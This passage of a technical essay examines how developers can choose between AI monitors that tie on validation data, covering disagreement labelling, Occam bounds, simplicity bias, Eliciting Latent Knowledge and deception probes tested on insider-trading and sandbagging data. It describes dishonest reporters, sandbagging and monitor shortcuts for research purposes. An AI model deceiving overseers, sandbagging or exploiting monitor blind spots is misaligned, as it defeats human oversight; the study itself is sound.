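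According to Kotawala's formula, the developer would have needed to label about 4,300 outputs drawn at random from all 100,000 for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size. The monitors would have disagreed on only about 87 of those outputs. Labelling about 80 outputs on which the monitors disagree gives the same chance.

Researchers have long used the idea to train classifiers. *Activized Learning* (2011) describes an algorithm by Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994) that requests a label only where the remaining candidates disagree. *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation* (Musgrove, Radtke and Haddad, 2023) applies the idea to evaluation. It compares a new classifier with a baseline of known performance by having people judge only the cases on which the two differ. In simulations, this cut the number of judgements by more than 90%. When there are many candidates,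 an algorithm from *All models are wrong, some are useful* (2024) can choose which cases to label within a fixed budget to find the most accurate classifier.

The developer should count the two kinds of disagreement separately. In the earlier deployment of 10,000 answers, A flagged 1,160 and B flagged none. Of 200 randomly chosen disagreements, about 31 would be real hallucinations and 169 would be false alarms. B is clearly better on accuracy alone. But from the same labels, the developer can estimate that A catches about 180 hallucinations that B misses and also raises about 980 false alarms, and then decide whether that tradeoff is acceptable.

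Labels on disagreements are also not enough for every score. Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings*, give an example with ten cases, four of them real failures. Both monitors flag three cases and both pass four. The first monitor also flags the other three, of which one is a real failure. The remaining three failures are among the cases on which the monitors agree, and F1, which balances recall and precision, depends on where:

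| Where the other three failures are | F1, first monitor | F1, second monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Among the cases both monitors passed | 0.20 | 0 |
| Among the cases both monitors flagged | 0.80 | 0.86 |

If both monitors miss the other failures, the first is better because it catches one failure and the second catches none. If both catch them, the second has the higher F1 because the first catches only one more failure and raises two false alarms.

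Choosing between two classifiers is much easier if a small difference in F1 is acceptable. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues compared 3,200 pairs of classifiers on batches of 500 cases. Labelling the cases where the two classifiers disagreed took about 55 labels on average. In 79% of comparisons, that was enough to choose a classifier whose F1 was certain to be within 0.01 of the better one's. Labelling some of the cases where they agreed settled the remaining comparisons and brought the average total to about 75 labels.

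Comparing monitors takes far more labels when the score depends on the order of their confidence than when it measures only accuracy. Suppose two uncertainty monitors accept the same two answers, but each is more confident about a different one. If one answer is wrong, the monitor that was more confident in it did worse, although both gave the same verdicts. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026) studied one such score, which penalises errors more heavily the earlier a classifier accepts them. Labels on the cases where the classifiers disagreed settled the choice by accuracy in all 108 comparisons, but never settled it by this score. To be certain which classifier was better by this score, a developer would have needed labels for at least 56% of the cases on average.

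A developer who accepts some risk of error can use fewer labels than that. But AUROC and the prediction-rejection ratio also depend on the order of the scores, so comparing monitors on either metric also requires labels for cases where their verdicts agree.

### What agreement can reveal without labels

Counting disagreements on new data costs nothing, so it would be convenient if the counts alone could identify the better monitor. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that they can at least help to predict accuracy. For many shifts, as Miller and colleagues had shown, the accuracies of different models follow a line:

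Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b

Finding a and b this way requires labels for the new data. Baek and colleagues measured how often pairs of neural networks agreed with each other on old images and on new ones. When the accuracies followed a line, the agreement rates did too, with almost the same a and b. A developer can therefore estimate a and b from unlabelled data and use them to predict accuracy on new data from the known accuracy on old data.

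For one pair of image collections, the agreement line had a = 0.857 and b = −0.205. For a model with 95% accuracy on the old images, this line gives a predicted accuracy of 88.6% on the new ones, compared with 87.9% from the line fitted with labels. A refined version of the method had an average error of about two points or less on seven of the eight shifts where the lines held, and 3.9 points on the eighth.

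A developer can also use the method to detect when in-distribution accuracy is a poor guide. On the tissue images from a new hospital, a linear fit explained only 26% of the variation in accuracy and 23% of the variation in agreement. The developer could have calculated the agreement figure without labelling any images.

The formula can't break a tie, though, because it predicts the same accuracy for any two monitors that had the same accuracy on the old data. The refined version also uses how often each monitor agrees with the others on the new data, so it can separate tied monitors if there are at least three. But it gives a lower estimate to a monitor that disagrees with the rest. If nine tied monitors detect the header and one checks the document, the one that checks the document gets the lowest estimate, even though it is the only sound monitor.

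Linear probes pose a further problem. Baek and colleagues found that the two lines matched only for neural networks, not for simpler classifiers such as logistic regression. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) later reported matching lines for linear classifiers trained on the frozen features of CLIP, a large image model, but only when each classifier started from different random weights. Classifiers that differed only in the order or selection of their training examples agreed too often on new data, so the method overestimated their accuracy. On corrupted images, the average error was about 15% of the true accuracy with random starting weights and 36% to 37% when only the order or selection of examples differed. A linear probe with a single best set of weights may not provide the variety that the method needs.

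There is no general guarantee for neural networks either. *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (2023) proves that whether the line appears in a simplified type of network depends on which random choices the networks share and how many parameters they have. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) likewise concludes that neither accuracy nor agreement follows a line under every shift. Disagreement on unlabelled data is a good guide to which cases to label, but the developer still needs the labels to know which monitor is right.

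### What a stress test can miss

A developer can build a test only for a shortcut that someone has thought of, and passing it may be little evidence about other shortcuts. When D'Amour and colleagues ran 100 language models through a range of stress tests, results on one test, HANS, had correlations of between −0.1 and 0.2 with results on the others. Failing a test is still a good reason to reject a monitor. Labelling a random sample of the monitors' disagreements in deployment helps to find unforeseen shortcuts, because the developer doesn't need a theory of why the monitors differ. If the preferred monitor is wrong on a recognisable group of cases, the developer may have found a new shortcut to test for. Disagreements can't reveal mistakes that all the monitors share, so the sample should also include some cases on which they agree.

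A developer who returns to the same stress test after every change will gradually fit the monitor to it. To limit this, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed each algorithm only 20 evaluations on the test domain, and they mentioned adding random noise to each reported score as an alternative. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) recommends using several test domains, since fitting all of them at once is harder. None of these measures replaces the separate reporting set, and a developer who changes the monitor after seeing the reporting results needs a new reporting set.

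A monitor may also pass by using a different shortcut. Suppose the developer makes supported answers with headers by pasting the header into ordinary chat prompts, and the pasted text leaves a double space. A monitor that detected the double space could score perfectly. EleutherAI's test with identical replies had a less obvious cue, because the difficulty of the question still predicted which replies were lies. A surface classifier trained on the stress test would find the double space, but probably not the difficulty of the questions. The developer can make a second set of cases by another method, such as collecting real prompts that already have headers. A monitor that passes the first set because of an accident in how the developer made that set will probably fail the second.

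## Should the simplest tied monitor be preferred?

A developer who has run out of stress tests may still have several tied monitors. A common choice is the simplest one, such as the probe with the fewest inputs or layers. This follows Occam's razor, the principle that among explanations that fit the evidence equally well, people should prefer the simplest. Learning theory provides a precise argument for a version of this principle, but the argument covers only new cases from the same source as the training data.

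### The argument and its premises

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, treats simplicity as a means to an end. Anyone who wants a guarantee that a model's error on its training data is close to its error on new data has to favour simplicity in some way. For two tied monitors, the argument needs four premises:

1. The monitors have the same error rate on the training data.
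2. Of two monitors with the same training error, the simpler one has a lower guaranteed limit on its error on new cases from the same source.
3. The developer should choose the monitor with the lower limit.
4. Error on new cases from that source is what matters in deployment.

The second premise follows from a theorem often called the Occam bound. Suppose the developer has a code for describing monitors in bits, fixed before seeing any data, in which no full description is the beginning of another. Let R̂ be a monitor's error rate on n independent training cases, R its true error rate on that source, and K the length of its description. With probability at least 1 − δ, every monitor in the code satisfies

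R ≤ R̂ + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The proof starts with Hoeffding's inequality. If the developer picks one monitor before seeing the data, the chance that its true error exceeds its training error by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). But the developer picks after seeing the data, so the limit has to hold for all the monitors at once. The developer can give each monitor a share δ × 2^(−K) of the permitted risk δ. In a code of this kind, the values of 2^(−K) add up to at most 1, so the total risk stays within δ. Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to δ × 2^(−K) and solving for t gives the square root. Monitors with longer descriptions get smaller shares of the risk, so their limits are looser.

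Only a few monitors have short descriptions, so intuitively it would be surprising if one of them fitted thousands of cases by luck. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) uses the same counting argument and suggests that it comes closer than one might expect to justifying Occam's razor mathematically.

With 10,000 training cases and δ = 0.05, the added term is:

| Monitor | K, in bits | Added term |
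|---|---|---|
| Short rule | 100 | 0.06 |
| Longer rule | 1,000 | 0.19 |
| Linear probe, 4,096 weights of 1 bit each | 4,096 | 0.38 |
| Linear probe, 4,096 weights of 16 bits each | 65,536 | 1.51 |

The last limit is useless, because no error rate can exceed 1. A large model can still have a meaningful limit if it compresses well. Wilson (2025) explains in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that researchers can train a network however they like, compress it, and use the compressed file size as K. Versions of this method have given useful guarantees for language models with billions of parameters.

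Wilson also argues for building a preference for simplicity into training instead of ruling out complex models. In one experiment, he fitted curves to three kinds of data, from simple to complicated. A flexible curve with a penalty on its more complicated terms did at least as well as both a simple curve and an unpenalised flexible one, whatever the amount of data. The test data came from the same source as the training data.

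### A lower limit is not a lower error

The third premise is weaker than it looks, because the bound is only a probable upper limit on a monitor's error. The monitor with the higher limit may still have the lower error. According to *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), the paper by Blumer and colleagues that named this line of work after Occam did not show that people should prefer a simple hypothesis to a complex one that fits equally well.

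Developers can also estimate error on familiar data better by measuring it on a validation set. If they trained 6,000 monitors before looking at that set, a 13-bit number is enough to identify any of them, so the Occam bound applies with K = 13 for every monitor. With 1,000 validation cases, the bound adds about 0.08 to the measured error, whether the monitor is a one-line rule or a large neural network. Two monitors with the same validation error therefore have the same bound. Simplicity is a useful guide when developers have only training scores, but tied monitors have usually been tested on validation data as well.

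### Simple in which language?

Sterkenburg points out that the length of a description depends on the language. If the developer has to write each monitor as a program from scratch, monitor B, the header detector, is much shorter than monitor A, the document checker. But if the developer writes instructions for an existing language model, A could be "Flag any claim that the document does not support", which has 49 characters, or 392 bits at 8 bits per character. B's instruction would have to quote the header. If the header had 80 characters, the quotation alone would take 640 bits, and A would be the simpler monitor.

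The bound holds for either language, provided the developer chose it before seeing the data. A developer who chose afterwards could invent a language that gives their favourite monitor the shortest description.

Counting adjustable numbers doesn't solve the problem, because models with only one can still be extremely flexible. For example, sine curves with a single adjustable number can label arbitrarily large sets of cases in every possible way. Sterkenburg prefers the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of cases that a class of models can label in every possible way. It doesn't depend on how we describe the models. But it measures a whole class, such as all linear probes on one layer, so it can't rank two probes from the same class.

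### Outside the training distribution

The fourth premise fails when the data change. Suppose B takes 100 bits to describe, A takes 1,000, and each is wrong on 10% of 10,000 training cases. The bound then limits B's error to about 16% and A's to about 29%. But if a software update adds the header to every prompt and 2% of answers are hallucinated, B is wrong on 98% of answers, while A is still wrong on 10%. The theorem remains true because the new answers don't come from the distribution it covers.

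When the distribution changes, a monitor's error rate can rise by at most the largest change in the probability of any set of cases. Adding this amount to the bound extends it to new data. In this example, supported answers with a header go from 5% of cases to 98%, so the added term is at least 0.93, which makes the bounds for both monitors useless. Even for a small shift, the term is the same for A and B, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

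Simplicity can still help under some distribution shifts. As the example with two activations showed, tied probes can disagree widely when an activation that hardly varied in training becomes large. A probe that ignores that activation isn't affected. Dropping inputs that add nothing on the training data therefore removes ways for a monitor to go wrong, provided those inputs don't become useful later.

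### When the simplest feature is the shortcut

Neural networks often rely on simple features even when their training doesn't explicitly favor simplicity. Shah and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which several features predicted the label equally well. They measured a feature's simplicity by how few straight pieces a classifier needed to make full use of it. The trained networks used only the simplest feature. Scrambling it reduced the AUROC to 0.5, the level of chance, while scrambling all the others left the AUROC at 1.0. The result held for three types of network, even when the datasets included more of the complex features.

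These datasets were partly synthetic because, according to *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023), earlier researchers had no general, rigorous definition of a feature. The paper provides one and establishes simplicity bias for networks with one hidden layer.

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, ran a similar test with collages of four pictures: a handwritten digit, a vehicle, a piece of clothing and a house number. In the training data, any one of the four was enough to identify the label. An ordinary network learned to use a few pixels of the digit. It was about 99% accurate when only the digit still indicated the label, and about 50% accurate when only one of the other pictures did.

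They then trained sets of networks with a penalty for relying on the same features, which produced candidates that used the harder pictures. Someone still had to choose among them, using labelled data from a new source or knowledge of the task. They note that the right choice depends on the task. A bird classifier should rely on shape and ignore background texture, but colour or texture may be more useful than shape for recognising traffic signs.

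The simplest feature for a monitor to use might be a header, the length of an answer or an instruction to lie. Choosing the simplest tied monitor would then make the problem worse, because training may already have favoured that feature. Simplicity bias can also do harm without an obvious shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that a model can serve some groups worse than others, even with balanced data, just because their examples are more complex for it to learn.

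Stacey and colleagues' results don't support a general preference for simpler or more complex probes. Some linear probes were less robust than small neural networks, but extra layers brought little benefit.

### Eliciting Latent Knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a tie that people could not break by labelling more of the cases they understand. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault and chooses its actions using a predictor, a model trained to forecast what the vault's camera will show. After some actions, a thief would take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, so the video would still show a diamond. To forecast that video, the predictor must have predicted what the thief would do, but the video shows nothing wrong.

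The developers therefore train a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal activations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. They can label the answers only in cases that people understand. Two different reporters would get all of those cases right. The direct translator puts the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions. The two disagree when a theft is too clever for any person to notice, because the human simulator then answers that the diamond is safe.

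If the labels contain human mistakes, the human simulator even scores better, because it reproduces those mistakes. Better labels would catch only some simulators. If a person planned a trick on the camera and then labeled the result, that label would catch a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer, but not one that simulates the best conclusion anyone could reach with human concepts.

Christiano and colleagues therefore look for a penalty that would make training favour the direct translator. They test each idea by trying to imagine a case where it fails.

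One proposal is to penalise complexity. The human simulator has to contain a model of everything a person knows that bears on the question, whereas the direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary between the predictor's concepts and human ones. But the dictionary can grow with the predictor, while the model of a person stays the same size. If the predictor represented the world as atoms, the translator would need long rules to work out whether a person was in the room. Suppose the human simulator takes 10 million bits and the translator takes one bit for each variable in the predictor. The penalty then favours the translator until the predictor has 10 million variables, and the human simulator after that.

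A penalty on computation time could favor the translator, because the predictor has already done most of its work. The translator can look up the predictor's conclusion, while the human simulator has to reason through the evidence again for each question. However, the simulator could still be faster, since looking things up might be slow in a predictor with 10¹³ variables and the training questions might need only a little human reasoning. Christiano and colleagues consider this counterexample less conclusive than the others because they can't rule out a training set with problems so hard that the translator would always be faster.

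*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also considers penalising a reporter according to how much of the predictor's computation must finish before the reporter can answer. This should favour the translator, which needs only the earlier variables that represent the diamond, over the human simulator, which needs the video that the predictor computes last. The penalty can fail if a careful thief first tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the tampering is complete, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain whether the thief will take it. A reporter that answers "safe" as soon as either the diamond's safety or the human's belief in it is certain can stop earlier than the translator. If this saves time on the training cases, the penalty favours the dishonest reporter.

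Another idea is to penalise reporters that would work with many different predictors. The human simulator needs only the video, so it should work with almost any predictor, while the translator depends on the details of one. But a human simulator could also be made to work with only one predictor, by first checking that it was connected to the expected one and giving nonsense answers otherwise.

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports that the center offered prizes for better ideas, received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, but had a counterexample to each of the main types of proposal. One proposal was to require that similar situations get similar answers. In a series of thefts where the thief puts up a false picture faster each time, until it goes up between two frames of the video, the human simulator's answer suddenly changes from "stolen" to "safe", while the translator's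 stays the same. But a predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, in which adding "not" changes the activations only slightly but describes a very different world. The translator's answers, rather than the human simulator's, would then change abruptly.

Other entrants proposed starting with a simple predictor and an honest reporter, then improving both in small steps, so that keeping the reporter honest at each step would be easier than switching to human simulation. This could fail if the predictor developed a second, quite different way of making predictions. Adding a human simulator for the new part might then be simpler than learning to translate it.

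These counterexamples show that each penalty can fail, but they don't show that it usually will. Christiano and colleagues look for the worst case because they want a method that still works for AI systems far more capable than people. Christiano put the chance that such a method exists at perhaps 50%. The counterexamples help a developer with ordinary probes by identifying what each penalty assumes. For instance, a complexity penalty assumes that translating the model's knowledge is simpler than predicting human judgements.

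### Does every preference assume something about deployment?

The no-free-lunch theorems are the general argument against preferring the simplest tied monitor. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) cites a version by Wolpert (1996) and Schaffer (1994), in which every learning method is right 50% of the time on unseen cases, averaged over every possible way of labelling them.

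Suppose two tied monitors, A and B, disagree on ten cases in deployment. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to label those cases. For every labelling that makes A right on seven and B on three, the opposite labelling reverses the scores. Averaged over all the labellings, each monitor is right on five. Choosing the simplest monitor therefore does no better on average than choosing the most complicated one or tossing a coin, unless some labellings are more likely than others.

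Some labellings are more likely than others. Goldblum and colleagues point out that almost all possible labellings are random noise that no program could compress, whereas real data have patterns. They compressed the labels of most of the datasets they tried. Even networks designed for images favoured correct labels over random ones on tabular data, such as records of airline delays and clicks. This is good evidence that simplicity helps with new cases from the same source. Goldblum and colleagues treat failures on out-of-distribution cases as a separate question.

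Compression also can't show that a pattern will last. Listing 10,000 labels, half of them "hallucinated", takes 10,000 bits. With the verdicts of a monitor that is right 90% of the time, we only need to record its errors, which takes about 4,690 bits. Adding the description of each monitor brings the total to 4,790 bits for B and 5,690 for A. Both monitors therefore compress the labels well, but B, the header detector, compresses them more.

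The philosopher John Norton makes a related objection, which Sterkenburg discusses. If simple models do well only where the world is simple in the same way, a preference for simplicity is just an assumption about the world, and any argument for it is circular. Sterkenburg replies that the preference can also be a good strategy, because someone who starts with simple models and allows more complex ones as data accumulate will eventually do well even if the truth is complicated. That reply works when the data keep coming from the same source, but a developer facing an unknown shift can't wait for more data to correct the choice, and so does need an assumption about deployment.

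But some assumptions are more plausible than others. One alternative to simplicity is to prefer the monitor whose performance is most stable across several sources of training data. The idea is that a shortcut is likely to work better in some sources than in others, while the property that the monitor should detect keeps the same relationship to the label. Suppose three monitors tie at 90% on a validation set drawn equally from two sources:

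| | Document checker | Header detector | Length detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first source | 94% | 98% | 90% |
| Accuracy, second source | 86% | 82% | 90% |
| Accuracy, both together | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The header detector's accuracy falls by 16 points between the sources, so a developer who prefers stable monitors would correctly reject it. With 500 cases from each source, the standard error of that difference is about 2 points, so the drop is very unlikely to be chance. The document checker's accuracy varies too, because the documents in the second source are harder. The most stable monitor is the length detector, which flags long answers. A developer who chose the monitor with the best result on its worst source would also pick it. In both sources, long answers happen to be hallucinated more often, so the length detector will be the wrong choice if that changes in deployment.

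Preferring stability therefore assumes that the available sources differ from each other in the same ways that deployment will differ from them. A developer can make this assumption more plausible by collecting sources that differ in length, layout, language and task. A third source in which length didn't predict the label would expose the length detector, but ten sources with the same relationship between length and hallucination would not. Building the preference for stability into training isn't reliable either, as the results of invariant risk minimisation on the coloured digits showed.

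Developers can also test such preferences on past shifts. For each shift, they would train candidates on the older data, keep those that tied, and apply a rule such as "take the simplest" or "take the most stable". They would then check whether the chosen monitor did better on the newer data than the median tied candidate. A useless rule would succeed about half the time. Nine successes in ten independent shifts would be fairly strong evidence for a rule, since a useless one would do that well only about 1% of the time.

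The test still assumes that future shifts will resemble past ones, which is doubtful if users are trying to evade the monitor. Most developers also have few past shifts. If they tried 20 useless, unrelated rules on five shifts, there would be a 47% chance that at least one rule succeeded every time. They should therefore choose one or two rules to test before they see the results.

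## Can the choice rest on what a monitor reads?

Suppose a developer inspects monitors A and B and finds that A's verdict depends on whether the document supports the answer, while B's depends only on the header. The developer can then choose A without any labels from deployment, because A checks the property that defines the label. B is 90% accurate because headers are linked to hallucinations in the validation data, and nothing suggests that the link will hold elsewhere. B could still turn out to be the better monitor if every hallucinated answer in deployment had a header and no supported answer did, but the developer has no reason to expect that.

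This reasoning works only if the developer knows what each monitor depends on, and if the preferred signal stays linked to the label when the data change. But a real linear probe is a list of several thousand weights, one for each activation, with no description of what each activation represents.

### Choosing a probe's inputs by their descriptions

Yoo and Skapars tested whether a language model could inspect a probe's inputs and pick out the useful ones. They started with their role-play deception probe for Llama-3.1-8B, which had transferred unevenly to two insider-trading datasets and one on sandbagging. They had trained it on 172 deceptive and 59 honest answers. The probe took 4,096 activations as input, so it had about 18 weights per training example, and many other probes would have fitted the same data.

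Yoo and Skapars re-described the activations using their first 100 principal components, which are the 100 perpendicular directions that capture the most variation across the training examples. Probes trained on labelled examples from the new datasets, using only these components, had AUROCs of 0.936 and 0.950 on insider trading and 0.869 on sandbagging. The components therefore contained the information needed to detect the new lies, but the role-play probe had failed to use it.

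Next, they searched for a better set of inputs, starting with no components and repeatedly adding whichever one most improved AUROC on labelled examples from the new dataset. The weights always came from the role-play data. The search stopped after an average of 8 to 15 components, depending on the dataset. Because it used labels from the new data, its result is an upper bound on what choosing components can achieve, and a developer without such labels couldn't run the search.

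Yoo and Skapars then tried using a language model, GPT-5-mini, to choose the components without any of the new data. For each component, the model received the eight role-play examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, described how the two groups differed, and rated from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. They told it to give low ratings to components that reflected habits of wording or task-specific phrases. No component received more than 6, and they trained a probe on the 19 that received a 6 in each of two runs.

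| Probe | Labels needed from the new dataset | AUROC, insider-trading report | AUROC, sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, all activations | None | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-play, 19 components chosen from descriptions | None | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen by the search | To choose the components | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the new dataset, 100 components | To fit the weights | 0.936 | 0.869 |

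The descriptions closed 78% of the gap between the original probe and the search on the insider-trading report, and 25% on sandbagging. On the other insider-trading dataset, the original probe's AUROC of 0.874 was too high for the comparison to be informative. Having fewer inputs doesn't explain the gains, because a probe trained on the 19 components with the greatest variation did much worse on both datasets in the table, and one trained on the 81 rejected components also did worse. The sandbagging result is weak because the gain of 0.056 is close to the margin of error, which is about 0.045 for each AUROC with 246 deceptive and 375 honest examples.

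The descriptions show what kind of signal transferred. Component 62 separated denials and deflections from answers that gave specific details. GPT-5-mini rated it 6, and the search had independently chosen it for both datasets in the table. Component 9 separated talk of illness and medical leave from talk of projects. GPT-5-mini rated it only 3, but the search had also chosen it for both datasets. Either GPT-5-mini underrated it or the search chose it by coincidence.

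Yoo and Skapars studied one language model and one training dataset, and they didn't alter any component to check that it carried the contrast its description named. They also report no scores on held-out role-play, so the study doesn't show whether the original probe and the 19-component probe would have tied.

### Why the largest weights are a poor guide

A simpler method is to keep the components that matter most to the role-play probe, judged by the size of each weight and how much the component varies. Yoo and Skapars tried this, and the resulting probe transferred about as well as the original. A large weight shows that a component helps separate lies from honest answers in the training data, which the validation score already reflects. Neither the weight nor the score can show whether the component will help on other data. GPT-5-mini gave its top rating to only one of the five components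 with the most influence on the role-play probe. It described others as picking up an explicit "No", stock phrases of denial or a forceful style.

Ranking the components by their importance to a probe trained on the new dataset also failed, and on sandbagging the result was worse than chance. A change of sign could explain this. Suppose confident wording goes with lying in role-play but with honesty in sandbagging. A probe trained on sandbagging would give that component a large negative weight, which would rank it near the top. But the final probe takes its weights from role-play, so it would treat confident wording as a sign of lying and get those sandbagging cases backwards.

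Probes that score almost the same can also have very different weights. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, trained logistic probes on activations from Gemma-2-9B, changing only the penalty on large weights. Training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%. They compared the probes using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, here with 16,384 entries. The probe with no penalty shared about 23 of its 30 most heavily weighted features with the probe given the lightest penalty, 18 with the next lightest, and only 4 with the heaviest.

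Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the features such a probe relies on are not well defined until someone picks an arbitrary penalty. A developer should therefore inspect the finished monitor, not a typical example of its design, and inspect it again after retraining. The result is also mildly encouraging, because inspection could never separate tied probes if they all depended on the same features.

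### A probe on the word embeddings

Knowing what a monitor reads can rule out some explanations of how it works. At layer 0, a language model's activations are its word embeddings, which represent each token before the model has processed any context. A probe there can respond to which tokens are present, but not to anything the model later computes from them.

Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, found such a probe while studying physics problems with irrelevant details, such as a kinetic energy problem that mentions the laboratory's floor area. The probes predicted whether changing the irrelevant detail would make a model much less confident in the correct answer. The best probe for a 64-layer DeepSeek model used layer 44 and had an AUROC of 0.703, while the best for Llama-3.1-8B used layer 0 and had an AUROC of 0.702. Mishra and colleagues interpreted the Llama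 result as a lexical signal, one that comes from the words themselves, and did not claim that they could monitor Llama this way.

The two probes monitor different models, so they don't strictly tie. But a developer who saw only their AUROCs would have had no reason to trust one more than the other.

Choosing a later layer doesn't rule out a lexical shortcut, because later activations still carry information about the words. On their main model, Qwen2.5-7B, Mishra and colleagues found that a layer-18 probe had an AUROC of 0.760, compared with 0.567 for a probe on the embeddings, which is good evidence that the later probe used more than individual words. Qwen's confidence fell furthest when an irrelevant number in the problem was close to the correct answer. However, in its most confident mistakes, the probe often flagged problems that had the same template as those cases but no such number.

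An odd best layer may also result from a bug. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) trained hallucination probes on seven language models, and for Pythia-410M the embedding layer was again the best. They caution that this could be an artefact of how they extracted the activations.

### Can the description be wrong?

A description of a feature can sound reasonable and still be false. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives the example of a feature that an earlier tool had labelled as third-person singular verbs. Text written to fit that label didn't activate the feature, which responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

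Writing new text is a useful check on a description because the description can fail it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) requires this of any check, since one that no explanation could fail would support any explanation. It also adopts Jacovi and Goldberg's (2020) distinction between plausible explanations, which convince people, and faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that verbal explanations are especially prone to false positives, because many plausible stories fit any behaviour.

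To check the description of component 62, a developer could write denials and detailed answers, with honest and dishonest versions of each. If the component responded to both kinds of denial, the description would be right, but the component would be detecting denial rather than deception.

Asking more language models for descriptions is a weaker check. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, point out that language models now usually write and grade the explanations of features, with no correct answer to compare against. Different models often contradict one another, and when they agree, they may share a bias. The failures that Kim and colleagues look for include explanations that miss a spelling pattern or a topic common to all the examples. Either omission could hide a shortcut from a developer who read only the explanation. Yoo and Skapars ran the rating twice, which removes some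 random variation but not a mistake that GPT-5-mini makes every time.

Researchers have used a similar filter on images. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) had GPT-5-mini rate descriptions of 4,096 directions in CLIP's weights on how strongly each related to background or location. The researchers then removed every direction that scored at least 3 out of 5, so that a bird classifier would rely less on scenery. The shortcut was already known, which made the task easier than predicting which signs of deception would transfer.

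### Does the signal have to cause the behaviour?

A developer might trust a monitor more if the language model used the signal that the monitor detects. Researchers test this by changing the signal inside the model and checking whether the output changes. In their main experiment, Tiwari and colleagues used a different probe, which separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98 when Gemma was told to answer deceptively. Only 12 of the 100 features most closely aligned with the probe were also among the 100 to which Gemma's answer was most sensitive. Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on the number removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

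Roy and colleagues tried to correct hallucinations by pushing a model's activations along a direction they had found with a probe. This did not correct any wrong answers in any of the seven models. They suggest that the direction may accompany hallucination without causing it, or that changing one layer at one position was too crude. The models may also never have learned the answers, since the questions were hard trivia, and moving activations along a truth direction cannot supply a missing fact. A fairer test would have checked whether the change made "I don't know" a more common answer.

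Tests that remove a signal can mislead as well. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, gives a simple example in which a model stores the same yes-or-no fact y twice:

h = (y, y)

Suppose a probe uses the first copy. Removing that copy leaves h′ = (0, y), so the probe fails, but a new probe can still read y from the second copy. The model's behaviour collapses if it also used the first copy and stays the same if it used the second. Neither result shows whether the model needs y, because y was available in both cases.

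Jiang found the same problem in small models trained on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. When Jiang removed the probe's direction, a retrained probe recovered the original accuracy in every case. Jiang recommends removing one direction after another until no linear probe does better than chance, then comparing the model's loss of accuracy with the loss from removing the same number of random directions. This procedure lowered the accuracy of two pretrained models by 71% and 89% in relative terms, while removing random directions lowered it by less than 3%. By the same reasoning, the 6% in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment doesn't show that Gemma made no use of the information in those features, since other features may have carried it too.

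Jiang's example also shows why a monitor doesn't need to detect a cause of the behaviour. If the monitor uses the first copy of y and the model uses the second, the monitor is perfect for as long as the copies agree. The difference matters only if something changes one copy without the other, as fine-tuning or a deliberate attack might. A monitor that used the same copy as the model would then keep tracking the behaviour. Evidence that a signal plays a causal role is therefore one reason to expect it to last.

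In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) measured detection and causal effect separately. GPT-2 small, an early language model, completed sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. Ten features each indicated that a particular name was the right completion. When Munigety rephrased the sentences, the features still had an AUROC of 1.00 as monitors, but the average effect of removing one fell from 0.89 to 0.42 on the model's internal scale of preference. Munigety concludes that AUROC is the right measure for monitoring and removal is the right test for intervention.

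The distinction is sound, but the experiment was easy for the monitors. The name didn't appear in the prompts of the negative examples, so a feature that detected only the presence of the name would also have had an AUROC of 1.00.

A developer who accepts a correlate of lying still has to judge whether it will keep holding. GPT-5-mini wrote that honest people also deny things and liars sometimes invent details, so component 62 detects a correlate even if its description is accurate. Denial is a natural way to hide insider trading, but a model that deliberately underperforms can give a wrong answer without denying anything, which may be why the chosen components helped much less with sandbagging.

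### Fixing the concepts before training

Inspection after training has to make sense of whatever directions the training happened to produce. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, propose choosing the concepts first. They built a library of more than 33,000 concepts, labelled over a trillion tokens of text with them, and trained a language model called Steerling-8B to route its predictions through a layer of concepts. The model's score for a possible output token y is then an exact sum:

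ℓ_y = Σ_c φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

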